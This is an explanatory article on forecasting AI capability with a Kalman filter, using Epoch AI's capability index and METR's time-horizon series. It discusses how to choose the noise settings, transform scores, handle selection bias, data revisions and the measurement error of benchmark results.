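# Tracking AI capability with a Kalman filter: estimating a hidden trend from noisy benchmark scores, and the forecast errors caused by wrong noise settings

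## What the filter estimates and why benchmark scores need it

A Kalman filter uses a series of imperfect measurements to estimate a changing quantity that nobody can observe directly. When a measurement arrives, the filter combines it with a prediction based on earlier measurements and returns a new estimate with a margin of error. Navigation systems use it to locate ships and spacecraft from noisy sensor readings. Forecasters can apply it to AI by treating capability as the hidden quantity and benchmark scores as the measurements. The filter then produces an estimate of current capability and a forecast with an interval around it.

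The engineer Rudolf Kálmán published the filter in 1960, although Thorvald Thiele and Peter Swerling had developed similar algorithms earlier. Stanley Schmidt of NASA's Ames Research Center saw that it could estimate a spacecraft's trajectory, and NASA built it into the Apollo navigation computer. Economists later adopted it, and the econometrician Andrew Harvey wrote a book on it, *Forecasting, Structural Time Series Models and the Kalman Filter* (1989), in which he splits an economic series into an unseen trend, seasonal swings and irregular noise. AI forecasting is closer to Harvey's problem than to Kálmán's. Engineers know the laws of motion and can test a sensor on a bench, whereas economists often have only one short series from which they must estimate both how much the trend moves and how large the measurement errors are.

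### What a benchmark score leaves out

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and an AI model's score is usually the share of tasks it gets right. The score depends on the model's ability, but also on how hard the tasks happen to be. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, write the relation as

score = σ(α(C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α sets how steeply scores rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Far above or below that point the curve is nearly flat, and large differences in capability barely change the score.

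WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reading, shows the effect. Ho and colleagues use it to anchor their scale (D = 0, α = 1) and estimate capabilities of 1.60 for GPT-4, 2.51 for o3 and 2.65 for GPT-5. With those values, the formula predicts scores of about 83%, 92.5% and 93.4%. The predicted score rises by less than one percentage point from o3 to GPT-5, and a change of prompt could easily hide that difference. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) calls a benchmark "saturated" when its score differences no longer separate models of different capability.

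Scores also change for reasons that have little to do with the model. Ho and colleagues list the prompt, the scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools and manages its steps) and how much computing the model may use to answer. A high score also may not mean that a model does other work well. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, including the two that lead Epoch's own capability index.

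*Latent capability* is the unobserved quantity that forecasters take benchmark scores to reflect. Ho and colleagues treat it as a single number, mainly for simplicity. They acknowledge that this is a simplification, since one model may be better at code and another at images, but they found afterwards that one number predicts most benchmark scores fairly well.

*The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) models a score as a signal of hidden quality that carries both random noise and a systematic bias, which can arise, for instance, when test questions leak into the training data. Random noise pushes some scores up and others down, so the filter can reduce it by combining many scores. Combining scores doesn't reduce a bias that raises them all by the same amount, so the filter will then overestimate latent capability.

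### The two main public series

Two organisations publish series long enough to forecast from. Epoch AI maintains the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which uses the S-curve approach to turn scores on many benchmarks into one number per model. The scale is arbitrary, and Epoch AI fixed it by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It refits all the values together, so a model's number can shift slightly when new data arrive for other models. Epoch AI treats a ten-point gain as the same improvement anywhere on the scale. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, disputes this, arguing that modelling assumptions determine the spacing between scores, much as they do for IQ.

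METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, measures the *time horizon*, which is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI completes with a given probability, usually 50%. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed skilled people on software tasks, ran AI agents on the same tasks, and fitted a curve to find the task length at which each agent would succeed half the time. The horizon was 2 seconds for GPT-2 and 110 minutes for o3. Because the horizon has doubled repeatedly, forecasters work with its logarithm, which follows a straight line when the doubling is steady.

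Both series are estimates. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, contrast METR's chart with the Keeling Curve, which plots direct measurements of atmospheric carbon dioxide. They also observe that release dates play no part in estimating a horizon. The same is true of the framework behind the ECI. Since neither method assumes anything about the pace of progress, a forecast requires an added assumption about how capability changes from one date to the next. A state-space model is one way to add it.

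The need for such care has grown as models have improved. In May 2026, METR added a warning to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its existing tasks. That November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

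### Two equations

The model uses two ideas from statistics, variance and the Gaussian distribution. *Variance* measures how widely a random quantity scatters, and is the average squared distance of its values from their average. Its square root, the standard deviation, is in the same units as the quantity itself. A *Gaussian* (or normal) distribution is a bell curve completely determined by its average and variance. About 95% of its values fall within two standard deviations of the average. If errors in the ECI were Gaussian with a variance of 4 (an invented figure), the standard deviation would be 2 points, and about 19 values in 20 would fall within 4 points of the truth.

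A *state-space model* is a pair of equations, one for how the hidden quantity moves and one for how measurements arise from it. In the simplest case, this month's latent capability is last month's plus a random change. A *reading*, meaning one benchmark result or one index value used as a noisy measurement, is the latent capability at that date plus a random error. With x for latent capability and y for the reading:

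x(t) = x(t−1) + w(t), where w(t) has mean 0 and variance Q

y(t) = x(t) + v(t), where v(t) has mean 0 and variance R

Q is the *process variance*, which describes how unevenly progress arrives, as when a quiet quarter is followed by a new training method that improves every laboratory's models. R is the *measurement variance*, which covers every source of error in a reading, including the small number of tasks, the choice of scaffold, and wrong estimates of how long a task takes a person. The basic filter assumes that all the random terms are independent of one another. Statisticians call this pair of equations a *local level model*. Because frontier AI has been improving, forecasters normally add a fixed monthly gain, or drift, to the first equation. The result is a local level model with drift, in which w(t) is the departure from the usual pace.

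A random change w stays in x and affects every later reading, while a random error v affects only one. With enough readings, a forecaster can use this difference to tell the two apart, but not on the day a single surprising score arrives.

*Computation-Aware Kalman Filtering with Model Selection for Neural Dynamics* (2026) gives the general form of these equations and states that, if the relations are linear and the randomness is Gaussian, the filter yields the exact probability distribution of the hidden quantity given the readings so far. Without the Gaussian assumption, the filter still has the smallest average squared error of any linear estimator. Both results require the correct Q and R.

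### A new model above the line

When capability is plotted against release date, the points may rise roughly along a line until a new model lands well above it. The chart alone cannot show why. Capability may have jumped, in which case forecasts should start from the higher level, or the tasks may have happened to favour that model, and the next few points will fall back towards the old line.

Forecasters faced this problem in February 2026. According to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of about 5 hours, and METR estimated about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) puts the doubling time since 2023 at 130.8 days. At that rate, the time horizon would have grown from 5 hours to about 7.4, so the new estimate was about 60% above the trend. But the estimate was so uncertain that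 its 95% interval, 5.3 to 66 hours, included the trend value of 7.4.

Q and R say how to divide such a gap. Suppose for simplicity that the forecaster knows the previous level exactly. The gap g between reading and prediction is then w + v, a real change plus an error. Under Gaussian assumptions the most probable split makes w²/Q + v²/R as small as possible, and a little algebra gives

w = g × Q / (Q + R)

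If R is four times Q, a fifth of the surprise counts as progress. Doubling both variances leaves the split as it was, because only the *noise ratio* q = Q/R matters here, though the forecast interval gets wider. (In practice the previous level is uncertain too, which raises the share, and the filter's recursion keeps account of that.)

The estimates below come from applying the rule to Opus 4.6 on a logarithmic scale. The ratios are invented for illustration. Q is the variance of real change over the whole two and a half months, and the 5-hour starting point is assumed to be exact.

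| Assumed variances | Share of the surprise counted as progress | Estimated horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Q = 0 | 0% | 7.4 hours |
| R is four times Q | 20% | 8.2 hours |
| Q equals R | 50% | 9.4 hours |
| Q is four times R | 80% | 10.9 hours |
| R = 0 | 100% | 12 hours |

Extending both rows by 330 days at the same doubling time gives about 43 hours for the top row and about 69 hours for the bottom row, although both use the same data.

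Cotra did not take the 12-hour estimate literally, but still raised the forecast for the end of 2026 from a median of 24 hours to a guess of more than 100. One reason, separate from the headline number, was that Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of the 19 tasks estimated to take people over 8 hours, at least some of the time. The revision goes beyond the bottom row of the table. To get from 12 hours to 100 in 330 days, the horizon has to double about every 108 days, so Cotra's guess implies a faster pace as well as a higher level. A model with fixed drift cannot represent a change of pace, so a forecaster who wants to allow for one must let the slope vary too.

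### Straight lines and latest scores

The first and last rows of the table correspond to two common practices. Someone who fits a straight line through all the readings assumes that Q is zero, so that capability gains the same amount every month and any reading off the line is measurement error. Kwa and colleagues forecast this way, fitting the logarithm of the horizon by ordinary least squares. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares eight kinds of trend, including a hyperbola and a pair of separate lines, and fits each by unweighted least squares. Some of these trends can bend, but all of them assume that capability never departs from the trend at random.

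The assumption is convenient when there are few data points, and it keeps a forecaster from overreacting to every new score. But it has already led to a forecast error. Ho and colleagues fitted a line to the frontier models available at the start of September 2024, a date they chose to make the test hard. The line slightly underestimated progress over the following year, when reasoning models (trained to work through a problem at length before answering) set every new record. A line can adapt to such a change only by tilting slowly as new points accumulate, because the oldest points still count in full.

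Taking the latest score at face value, by contrast, assumes that R is zero. Anyone who announces that AI "now has a 12-hour time horizon" has made that assumption, perhaps without noticing. If the next leading model measured 8 hours, the same person would have to conclude that the frontier time horizon had fallen by a third, even though Opus 4.6 was still available.

Published forecasts of the ECI and the time horizon mostly use fitted lines and curves, and there appears to be no published Kalman-filter forecast of either series. The closest work is on related problems. *Agent Delivery Engineering Predictive Reliability Framework* (2026) runs a Kalman filter on a deployed AI agent's reliability score to estimate how far the agent has degraded and how fast. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), which builds a price index for AI services, adjusts each model's estimated capability by weighing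 the variance of the estimate's error against the variance of true capability across models. This is the same trade-off as between R and Q, except that the adjustment doesn't model change over time.

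## Building a capability series from benchmark results

A filter needs a series of dated numbers. To build that series from benchmark results, a forecaster must choose a scale, decide which models to include, date each score and track later revisions. A mistake at any of these steps can look like a change in the pace of progress, and adjusting Q and R afterwards won't fully correct it.

### Why percentages need a transformation

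In the equation y(t) = x(t) + v(t), one more unit of capability adds the same amount to the reading at every level. Percentage scores don't work this way because they can't exceed 100%. Suppose a benchmark score has been rising by 4 points a month and has reached 94%. A filter with that drift predicts 98% next month and an impossible 102% the month after. When the real score levels off below 100%, the filter will treat the flattening as a slowdown in AI progress.

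The usual remedy is the *logit*, the natural logarithm of the odds of success:

logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

The logit is the inverse of the S-shaped curve σ, so it undoes the flattening at both ends. Scores of 50%, 73%, 88% and 95% have logits of about 0, 1, 2 and 3. A rise from 50% to 55% adds 0.20 to the logit, while a rise from 90% to 95% adds 0.75.

The logit magnifies errors as well as gains when scores are near 0% or 100%. An error of one percentage point moves the logit by about 0.04 when the score is 50% and by about 0.21 when it is 95%, so scores from a nearly saturated benchmark need a larger measurement noise variance, R. At exactly 0% or 100% the logit is infinite. Epoch AI avoids a similar problem in its index by treating scores below 0.1% as 0.1% and scores above 99.9% as 99.9%.

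The logit also assumes that scores can range from 0% to 100%. Random guessing earns about 25% on a test with four options per question, and mistakes in the answer key may keep even a perfect model below 100%. For one of its other indices, Epoch AI subtracts the guessing rate from the raw score, then divides by the ceiling (the highest achievable score) minus the guessing rate. With a guessing rate of 25% and a ceiling of 95%, a raw score of 60% becomes (60 − 25) / (95 − 25), or 50%.

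### The ECI formula

A logit series from a single benchmark ends when models saturate the benchmark. The ECI lasts longer because it places many benchmarks on one scale, using the formula score = σ(α(C − D)) from the previous section. Solving for capability gives

C = D + logit(score) / α

so once the difficulty D and the slope α are known, any score implies a capability. To show what the slope does, Epoch AI compares WeirdML, a test of machine-learning coding, with ARC-AGI, a set of abstract reasoning puzzles. It gives both a difficulty of 145.4.

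| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

The last row follows from the formula. The logits of 20% and 80% are −1.39 and +1.39, so the distance between them is 2.77/α.

A steeper benchmark measures capability more precisely, but over a narrower range. Near the midpoint, the expected score rises by α/4 per ECI point, which is 2 percentage points for WeirdML and about 5 for ARC-AGI. A scoring error of 5 percentage points therefore shifts the implied capability by 2.5 ECI points on WeirdML and about 1 on ARC-AGI. At an ECI of 160, the formula predicts a score of 76% on WeirdML and 96% on ARC-AGI, which leaves little room to detect further progress on ARC-AGI.

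Nobody knows the difficulties and slopes beforehand, so Epoch AI estimates them together with the capabilities, from all the scores at once. It includes a model only if at least four of the model's scores fall between 10% and 90%, but then uses all of that model's scores, including those outside that range. The resulting value of C can go into the filter as a reading without further transformation.

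The scale is still only roughly linear, because the formula gives every benchmark the same S-shaped curve, varying only its position and steepness. The formula also assumes that one number describes each model. When Ho and colleagues compared predicted with actual scores, the average R² (the share of variation that the formula explains) was 0.71 for benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 for those with more than 40. Some of the errors followed a pattern, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 doing better than predicted on SWE-Bench Verified, a coding test, and several Claude models doing worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. A model's ECI therefore depends partly on which benchmarks people ran it on.

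### The logarithm of the time horizon

For METR's series the natural scale is the base-2 logarithm of the time horizon, on which every doubling adds 1. METR's original method fits a line for each AI,

logit(probability of success) = a − b × log₂(human time)

and the 50% horizon is the point where the right-hand side equals zero, at log₂(human time) = a/b. The method assumes that tasks get harder for an AI in a straight line as the logarithm of human time increases.

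Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption in October 2026 on METR's 228 tasks and 26 AIs. They replaced the straight line with a flexible curve that could bend but never fall, and estimated each task's difficulty separately from the AIs' successes and failures. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, and rose almost linearly elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. When they set aside whole families of related tasks and predicted the AIs' results on them, the flexible curve did better than a straight line on all 12 measures. Most of the improvement was for AIs with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, roughly the GPT-4 generation. For the strongest AIs, the two methods gave nearly the same results.

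If an AI's underlying ability improved at a constant rate, its horizon calculated from the flexible curve would climb steadily to 2 minutes, jump to 30 minutes, and then resume its earlier pace. A filter run over the whole history would wrongly estimate a burst of progress at the jump.

METR's published horizons seem largely to avoid this problem, somewhat by accident. When Nguyen and Fithian rescaled their ability estimates to METR's units, the estimates matched the logarithms of METR's horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), more closely than their own corrected horizons did. METR's straight-line method may therefore be measuring ability and expressing it in minutes. That is convenient for a filter, but it gives less reason to read "30 minutes" literally as a task length. Nguyen and Fithian warn that the near-linear relation may not hold for tasks longer than those METR has tested.

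The human times are uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data allowing for this uncertainty. A systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. Because the filter uses the logarithm of the horizon, multiplying every horizon by 2.3 adds 1.2 to every reading, which shifts the estimated level without changing the slope. At METR's doubling time of 130.8 days, that shift equals about 157 days of progress. ErnestScribbler could not test one potentially more serious bias. If METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, the human times would be too short by an amount that increases with difficulty, and the slope would be wrong too.

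The two public scales mostly agree. Ho and colleagues fitted a straight line between their capability estimates and the logarithm of METR's horizon and found an R² of 0.85. Their conversion is

time horizon in minutes = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58)

where C is on their original scale, not the ECI's. For o3, with C = 2.51, it gives 108 minutes, close to the 110 that Kwa and colleagues measured.

### Which models to include

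Epoch AI prepared its data in four ways when it tested whether progress had sped up, and reached the same broad conclusions with each:

- *State of the art on release* keeps a model only if it scored strictly higher than every earlier one. Epoch AI and METR had both used this rule in earlier analyses. The result is a *frontier series*.
- *Named releases* keeps the main numbered models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whether or not they set a record, and leaves out minor variants.
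- *Daily maximum* gives every calendar day the best score available on that day, so the value stays flat until someone sets a new record.
- *Daily interpolated* draws a straight line from each record to the next.

Epoch AI added the interpolated version because more frequent releases can look like faster progress. Suppose, for illustration, that laboratories' internal capability rises by one point a month. If they release a model every six months, the best public model is on average 3 points behind. If they switch to monthly releases, the average gap shrinks to half a point. The daily maximum then gains an extra 2.5 points during the switch, although research has not sped up.

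Neither the daily maximum nor the interpolated daily series suits a Kalman filter. If 60 days pass between records, the daily maximum repeats one reading 60 times, with the same error each time. The filter assumes independent errors, so it would treat the copies as 60 separate measurements. With a standard deviation of 2 points per reading, the average of 60 independent readings would have a standard deviation of 0.26, so the filter's interval would become far too narrow. Interpolation causes a different problem in a backtest, which is a trial forecast from a past date. The interpolated value for a day in March depends on the record set in May, so a forecast from that day would use data that wasn't yet available.

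A frontier series contains no copied or interpolated values, but it favors readings that are too high by chance. Suppose each index reading is 2 points too high or 2 points too low, with equal probability. Model A has a true capability of 150, so its reading is 148 or 152. Model B comes out later and enters the series only if its reading is higher than A's. The table shows the average error in B's reading when it enters. All the figures are invented.

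| True gain from A to B | How often B enters the series | Average error in B's reading when it enters |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 1 time in 4 | +2.0 |
| 1 point | 3 times in 4 | +0.7 |
| 5 points | always | 0 |

In the middle row, B's true capability is 151 and its reading is 149 or 153. Both readings beat A's if A reads 148, but only 153 beats A's if A reads 152. B therefore beats A in three equally likely cases, with errors of −2, +2 and +2, which average two thirds of a point. B's errors average zero across all its possible readings, so the bias comes entirely from discarding the low ones.

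The upward bias from using the highest reading shrinks when each new model is much better than the last and grows when releases are close together or readings are noisy. For example, if five laboratories release equally capable models, the highest of the five readings will be about 1.9 points too high on average.

A constant bias would shift the filter's level without changing its slope. But if laboratories start to release models more often, or if harder tasks make the readings noisier, the bias grows over time and looks like faster progress. The frontier rule also removes evidence about R. When a high reading is a fluke, the next few models tend to score lower, and the fall shows that the first reading contained error. A frontier series can never fall, so an estimate of R based on it will probably be too small.

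Named releases are safer because a model enters by its name, not its score. Some selection remains, since a company may be less willing to give a new version number to a model that did badly in its own tests. The meaning of x also changes to the typical capability of the leading companies' main models, which is lower than that of the best one. R then has to cover real differences between companies as well as measurement error. Ho and colleagues found that their top ten models were within about 0.2 units of one another, and the frontier was gaining 0.55 units a year, so these differences amounted to roughly four months of progress.

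### Dates and gaps

AI companies release models at irregular intervals, which a Kalman filter can handle as long as the forecaster measures time in days or months rather than in releases. Random changes accumulate, so if Q is the variance of the change in one month, the variance over d months is d × Q. The expected gain is d times the monthly drift. With Q = 1 (a value chosen for illustration), the standard deviation of the random change is 1 point over one month and 1.6 points over two and a half months, the time between Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. In a month without a release, the filter makes a prediction but has no reading to correct it, and the forecaster shouldn't make one up.

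Two models may also come out on the same day. If one is a smaller, cheaper version of the other, it isn't a reading of frontier capability, and the forecaster can exclude it by name. If they are the main models of two companies, the filter can process one after the other with no time between them, or the forecaster can enter their average. The average of two independent readings has half the variance of one, but errors in the ECI are not fully independent, because the models share benchmarks whose difficulty and slope Epoch AI has to estimate. The variance of the average is therefore somewhat more than half. Keeping only the higher reading would again favor scores that are too high by chance.

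Models are often evaluated some time after their release. METR says it may not have a measurement for some time after a model comes out, and that it skips some models entirely. Each reading therefore needs both a release date and a publication date. The release date sets its place in the series, because the model had its capability from then on, and the publication date shows when forecasters could first have known the score. If a model comes out in March and its score appears in June, the reading belongs to March, but a backtested forecast from April must leave it out. Once the score appears, the forecaster can rerun the filter from March, which takes almost no time with so few readings.

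Eligibility rules can also delay the strongest models' entry into the ECI. The index requires four mid-range scores, which a new model that scores above 90% on most of the benchmarks run so far won't have until someone tests it on harder ones.

### Revisions

A published value can change after a forecaster has used it, and the ECI changes most often. When Epoch AI updates the data, new scores for one model can change a benchmark's estimated difficulty, which can then change the estimated capability of every other model tested on that benchmark.

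Ho and colleagues think some of these changes will probably be downward, because their difficulty estimates for the newest benchmarks are likely somewhat too high. Few models have done well on these benchmarks, and most scores lie on the flat part of the curve. Suppose a benchmark has a slope of 0.1 and an estimated difficulty of 160 (both invented). A score of 20% then implies a capability of 146.1. If results from better models later lower the estimated difficulty to 157, the same score implies 143.1. A model's scores on other benchmarks would reduce the change, but estimates for frontier models depend most on the newest benchmarks.

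The ECI's two fixed points, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, are another source of revisions. Epoch AI first estimates capabilities on a raw scale and then converts them:

ECI = 130 + 20 × (C − C_Sonnet) / (C_GPT-5 − C_Sonnet)

Suppose the hypothetical raw values are 0 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 2 for GPT-5 and 3 for a newer model, which gives the newer model an ECI of 160. New benchmark results then raise the raw estimate for GPT-5 to 2.2. GPT-5 stays at 150 by definition, but the newer model falls to 157.3 even though its own raw estimate hasn't changed. Any error in the raw estimates for the two fixed models therefore affects the ECI scores of all the other models.

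METR revises its task suite in larger steps. Its Time Horizon 1.1, published in January 2026, increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53. METR estimates that 31 of the tasks take people eight hours or more, but only five of those estimates are based on actual human attempts. METR (2026) re-estimated 14 of the 33 models in the earlier version. It left out others because they were no longer publicly available, would have needed large changes to their scaffold, or were too far behind the frontier to affect the trend. METR attributes most of the changes in the estimates to the new tasks and random variation between runs, and a smaller part to new evaluation software.

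A forecaster who uses version 1.1 values where they exist and version 1.0 values elsewhere combines two different measurements in one series. If version 1.1 gives systematically higher values, and mostly recent models have them, the combined series will overstate growth. METR keeps the two versions separate on its website, so a forecaster can use only one.

Revisions matter most in backtests. A forecast dated September 2024 should use only the values available that month. Today's ECI values for the same models draw on later benchmarks and on the scores of later models, which makes the old readings look less noisy than they were at the time. Economists face the same problem with national accounts, and they save a dated copy of the data, called a *vintage*, after each revision. Nobody appears to have published a measure of how much the ECI typically changes between vintages, so a forecaster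 can't assume that the effect is small.

If no saved copy exists for a date, the forecaster can rebuild one by refitting the index to the scores published by then. Ho and colleagues released their code, and their version takes a few seconds to fit. Epoch AI's current version uses a slower Bayesian method, so the results won't match exactly. A rebuilt index for September 2024 can't use GPT-5 at 150 as a fixed point, because OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 until August 2025. The forecaster has to choose two older models as fixed points and keep them throughout the backtest.

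### The data available in December 2026

METR updated the time-horizon chart point by point until May 2026, when it added Claude Mythos. In November Kinniment and colleagues published a larger update. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in *MIT Technology Review*, the update added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than the earlier ones. Some AI capabilities were still improving exponentially, but the models did worse on work that required judgement. AI models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who judged none of them useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A series built mainly from tasks that a computer can check may therefore rise faster than one that includes work requiring judgement.

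The longer tasks address the main weakness of version 1.1, its unreliability above 16 hours, but they also start a new version of the series. To join it to the old one, a forecaster needs models with a measured horizon in both versions. Suppose there are six, and their new horizons are on average 0.4 doublings lower, with a standard deviation of 0.5 among the differences (invented figures). The forecaster can add 0.4 doublings to the new readings, but this correction has a standard error of 0.5/√6, or about 0.2. At METR's doubling time, the correction equals 52 days of progress, with a standard error of about 27 days. Collecting more new readings won't reduce this error, because it affects all of them equally.

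The November update also includes METR's own capability index, the MCI, so there are now three candidate series. A filter can use several at once, with a separate measurement equation for each:

y(t) = c + k × x(t) + v(t)

The constants c and k convert latent capability into the units of that series. The filter will count the same evidence twice if two series rely on the same test runs and the forecaster treats their errors as independent. The MCI and the time horizon come from the same organisation, so a forecaster should check for shared runs before using both.

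The ECI is probably the easiest series to use for a first attempt. It covers many models, doesn't depend on estimates of human working time, and gives an interval for each value except the two fixed ones. Saving a dated copy at every update from the start will allow a fair test of the forecasts later.

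## Measuring how noisy each benchmark result is

Each reading in the series needs its own measurement variance, R. A dozen mid-range benchmark scores measure a model's capability better than four scores near 100%, so the filter should give a reading based on the dozen more weight. Researchers mostly report benchmark errors in percentage points, but the filter works in ECI points or doublings, so the forecaster has to convert the errors before adding them up.

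### From score error to capability error

On the ECI's S-shaped curve, the expected score is μ = σ(α(C − D)). The steepness of the curve at that point is α × μ(1 − μ), which is how much the expected score rises per ECI point. Dividing a small score error by the steepness gives the matching capability error:

capability error = score error / (α × μ(1 − μ))

The easiest score error to calculate comes from the limited number of questions. Suppose a benchmark's n questions are a random sample from a large pool, and the model answers each one once. Each answer is right with probability μ and so has a variance of μ(1 − μ). The average of n answers has a standard deviation of √(μ(1 − μ)/n), and dividing by the steepness leaves

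capability error = 1 / (α√(nμ(1 − μ)))

The table applies this formula to an invented benchmark with the same slope as ARC-AGI (0.21) and the same number of questions as GPQA Diamond (198), a graduate-level science benchmark. All errors are standard deviations.

| Expected score | Score error | Score gained per ECI point | Capability error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.6 percentage points | 5.3 percentage points | 0.7 ECI points |
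| 80% | 2.8 percentage points | 3.4 percentage points | 0.8 ECI points |
| 95% | 1.5 percentage points | 1.0 percentage points | 1.6 ECI points |

As a score rises from 50% to 95%, its error shrinks by more than half, but the curve relating score to capability becomes about five times flatter, so the error in estimated capability more than doubles. R, the square of that capability error, rises from about 0.5 to 2.4.

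The conversion treats the curve as straight across the width of the error, which is slightly wrong near the top. At a score of 95%, an error of one standard deviation makes capability look 1.4 points too low if the score is too low, and 1.8 points too high if the score is too high.

### Questions and repeated runs

An AI model can answer the same question correctly on one attempt and wrongly on the next. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls this variation "prediction noise" and calls the variation due to which questions are in the test "data noise". Evaluators can reduce prediction noise by running the benchmark several times, but they can reduce data noise only by adding questions.

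Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured both on 99 recent programming problems from the website LeetCode. They ran 16 models five times on each problem, under two prompts. If B is the variance of the success rate from one problem to another, and W is the average variance of repeated attempts at the same problem, then the average score over n problems and k runs has a variance of

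(B + W/k) / n

For the median model, W was about a third of B. At that ratio, the interval is 11% narrower with five runs than with one, and would be 14% narrower with unlimited runs. More runs could narrow the interval by at most 23% for any model. Repetition helped so little because the models got the same result on all five attempts at about 80% of the problems. METR saw a milder version of this pattern on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of them, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

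The 495 attempts are five tries at each of 99 questions, so they should not be counted as 495 separate questions. Zhou and colleagues found that counting them that way makes the interval about half as wide as it should be for predicting performance on new problems. With correct intervals, 12 of the 15 pairs of neighbours on their leaderboard could not be distinguished.

Repeated runs may also give similar results for reasons unrelated to the question, such as a server fault that affects every run launched that day. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), a reanalysis of METR's data, estimates this extra correlation by comparing runs from the same batch with runs from different batches. Where the correlation exists, METR's six runs per task provide less information than six independent runs would.

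Wang seems to reach the opposite conclusion about repetition, finding that prediction noise is usually larger than data noise. The main reason is that Wang compared pairs of models on the same questions. Questions that are hard for one model tend to be hard for another of similar ability, so subtracting one score from the other removes most of the variation in difficulty. Wang's example is HumanEval, a set of 164 coding problems. For two models that each solve about half, the standard error of the difference is 6 percentage points if the analyst ignores the pairing and uses one answer per problem. Pairing the answers and averaging over many runs reduces it to 1 or 2 points. Temperature, which controls how much a model's answers vary, also matters. Zhou and colleagues set it to 0.3, while Wang found that prediction noise dominates at more usual values of 0.7 to 1.

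A Kalman filter needs both results. If every model in a series answers the same questions, an unusually easy set raises all the readings but hardly affects the differences between them. The scatter of the readings around the trend then comes largely from prediction noise, and repeated runs reduce it by more than 14%. But the estimated level of capability depends on which questions the benchmark's makers chose. NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 summary of work by the US standards agency, makes the same distinction between "benchmark accuracy" (performance on this set of questions) and "generalized accuracy" (performance on all questions of the same kind). Latent capability is closer to generalized accuracy, which has the wider intervals. NIST notes that two models may differ clearly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

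The cancellation is weaker for models far apart in ability. Most questions that separated models in 2024 are too easy for 2026 models, so scores two years apart depend on different questions in the same benchmark.

### Prompts, scaffolds and providers

Changing the wording of a prompt usually has a small effect on recent models' scores. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that the open-weight model gpt-oss had average scores of 74% to 80% on GPQA Diamond across different prompts and temperatures. Chance alone could explain that range, since the benchmark has only 198 questions. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) tested four prompts on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and found accuracies between 83.9% and 85.3%. Prompt wording accounted for 2.7% of the variance in the estimated accuracy,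 and differences between questions accounted for about 80%.

Messing had also tried a fifth prompt, which left out the instruction to answer with a letter. The software cut off many of the responses because they ran too long. Keeping that prompt and marking the cut-off responses wrong would have raised prompt-related variance to 70% of the total. Prompt errors are therefore usually negligible but occasionally very large, and a single value of R describes them poorly.

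Scaffolds matter more. Epoch AI reports that switching the scaffold on SWE-bench Verified changes the score by up to 11% for GPT-5 and 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. Part of the effect is common to all models, but some models suit a given scaffold better than others do. Messing estimated this variation in fit from 17 models and six scaffolds on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, and found a standard deviation of 3.5 percentage points. Question sampling contributes a standard deviation of up to 5.3 points for a model that scores 50% on 89 tasks. Variances of independent errors add, so the total standard deviation is up to √(5.3² + 3.5²), or about 6.4 points. The intervals on the benchmark's official leaderboard include only the variation between reruns of the same tasks. They separate four of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models, whereas Messing's intervals overlap for all 16.

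Using an AI model as the grader adds another source of error to a benchmark. In a safety benchmark with three AI judges, Messing found that differences between the judges made up 44% of the variance in the average rating, and their disagreements over particular items made up another 17%. Across Messing's tests on safety and political ideology, standard errors that ignored such sources of error were 53% to 70% too small.

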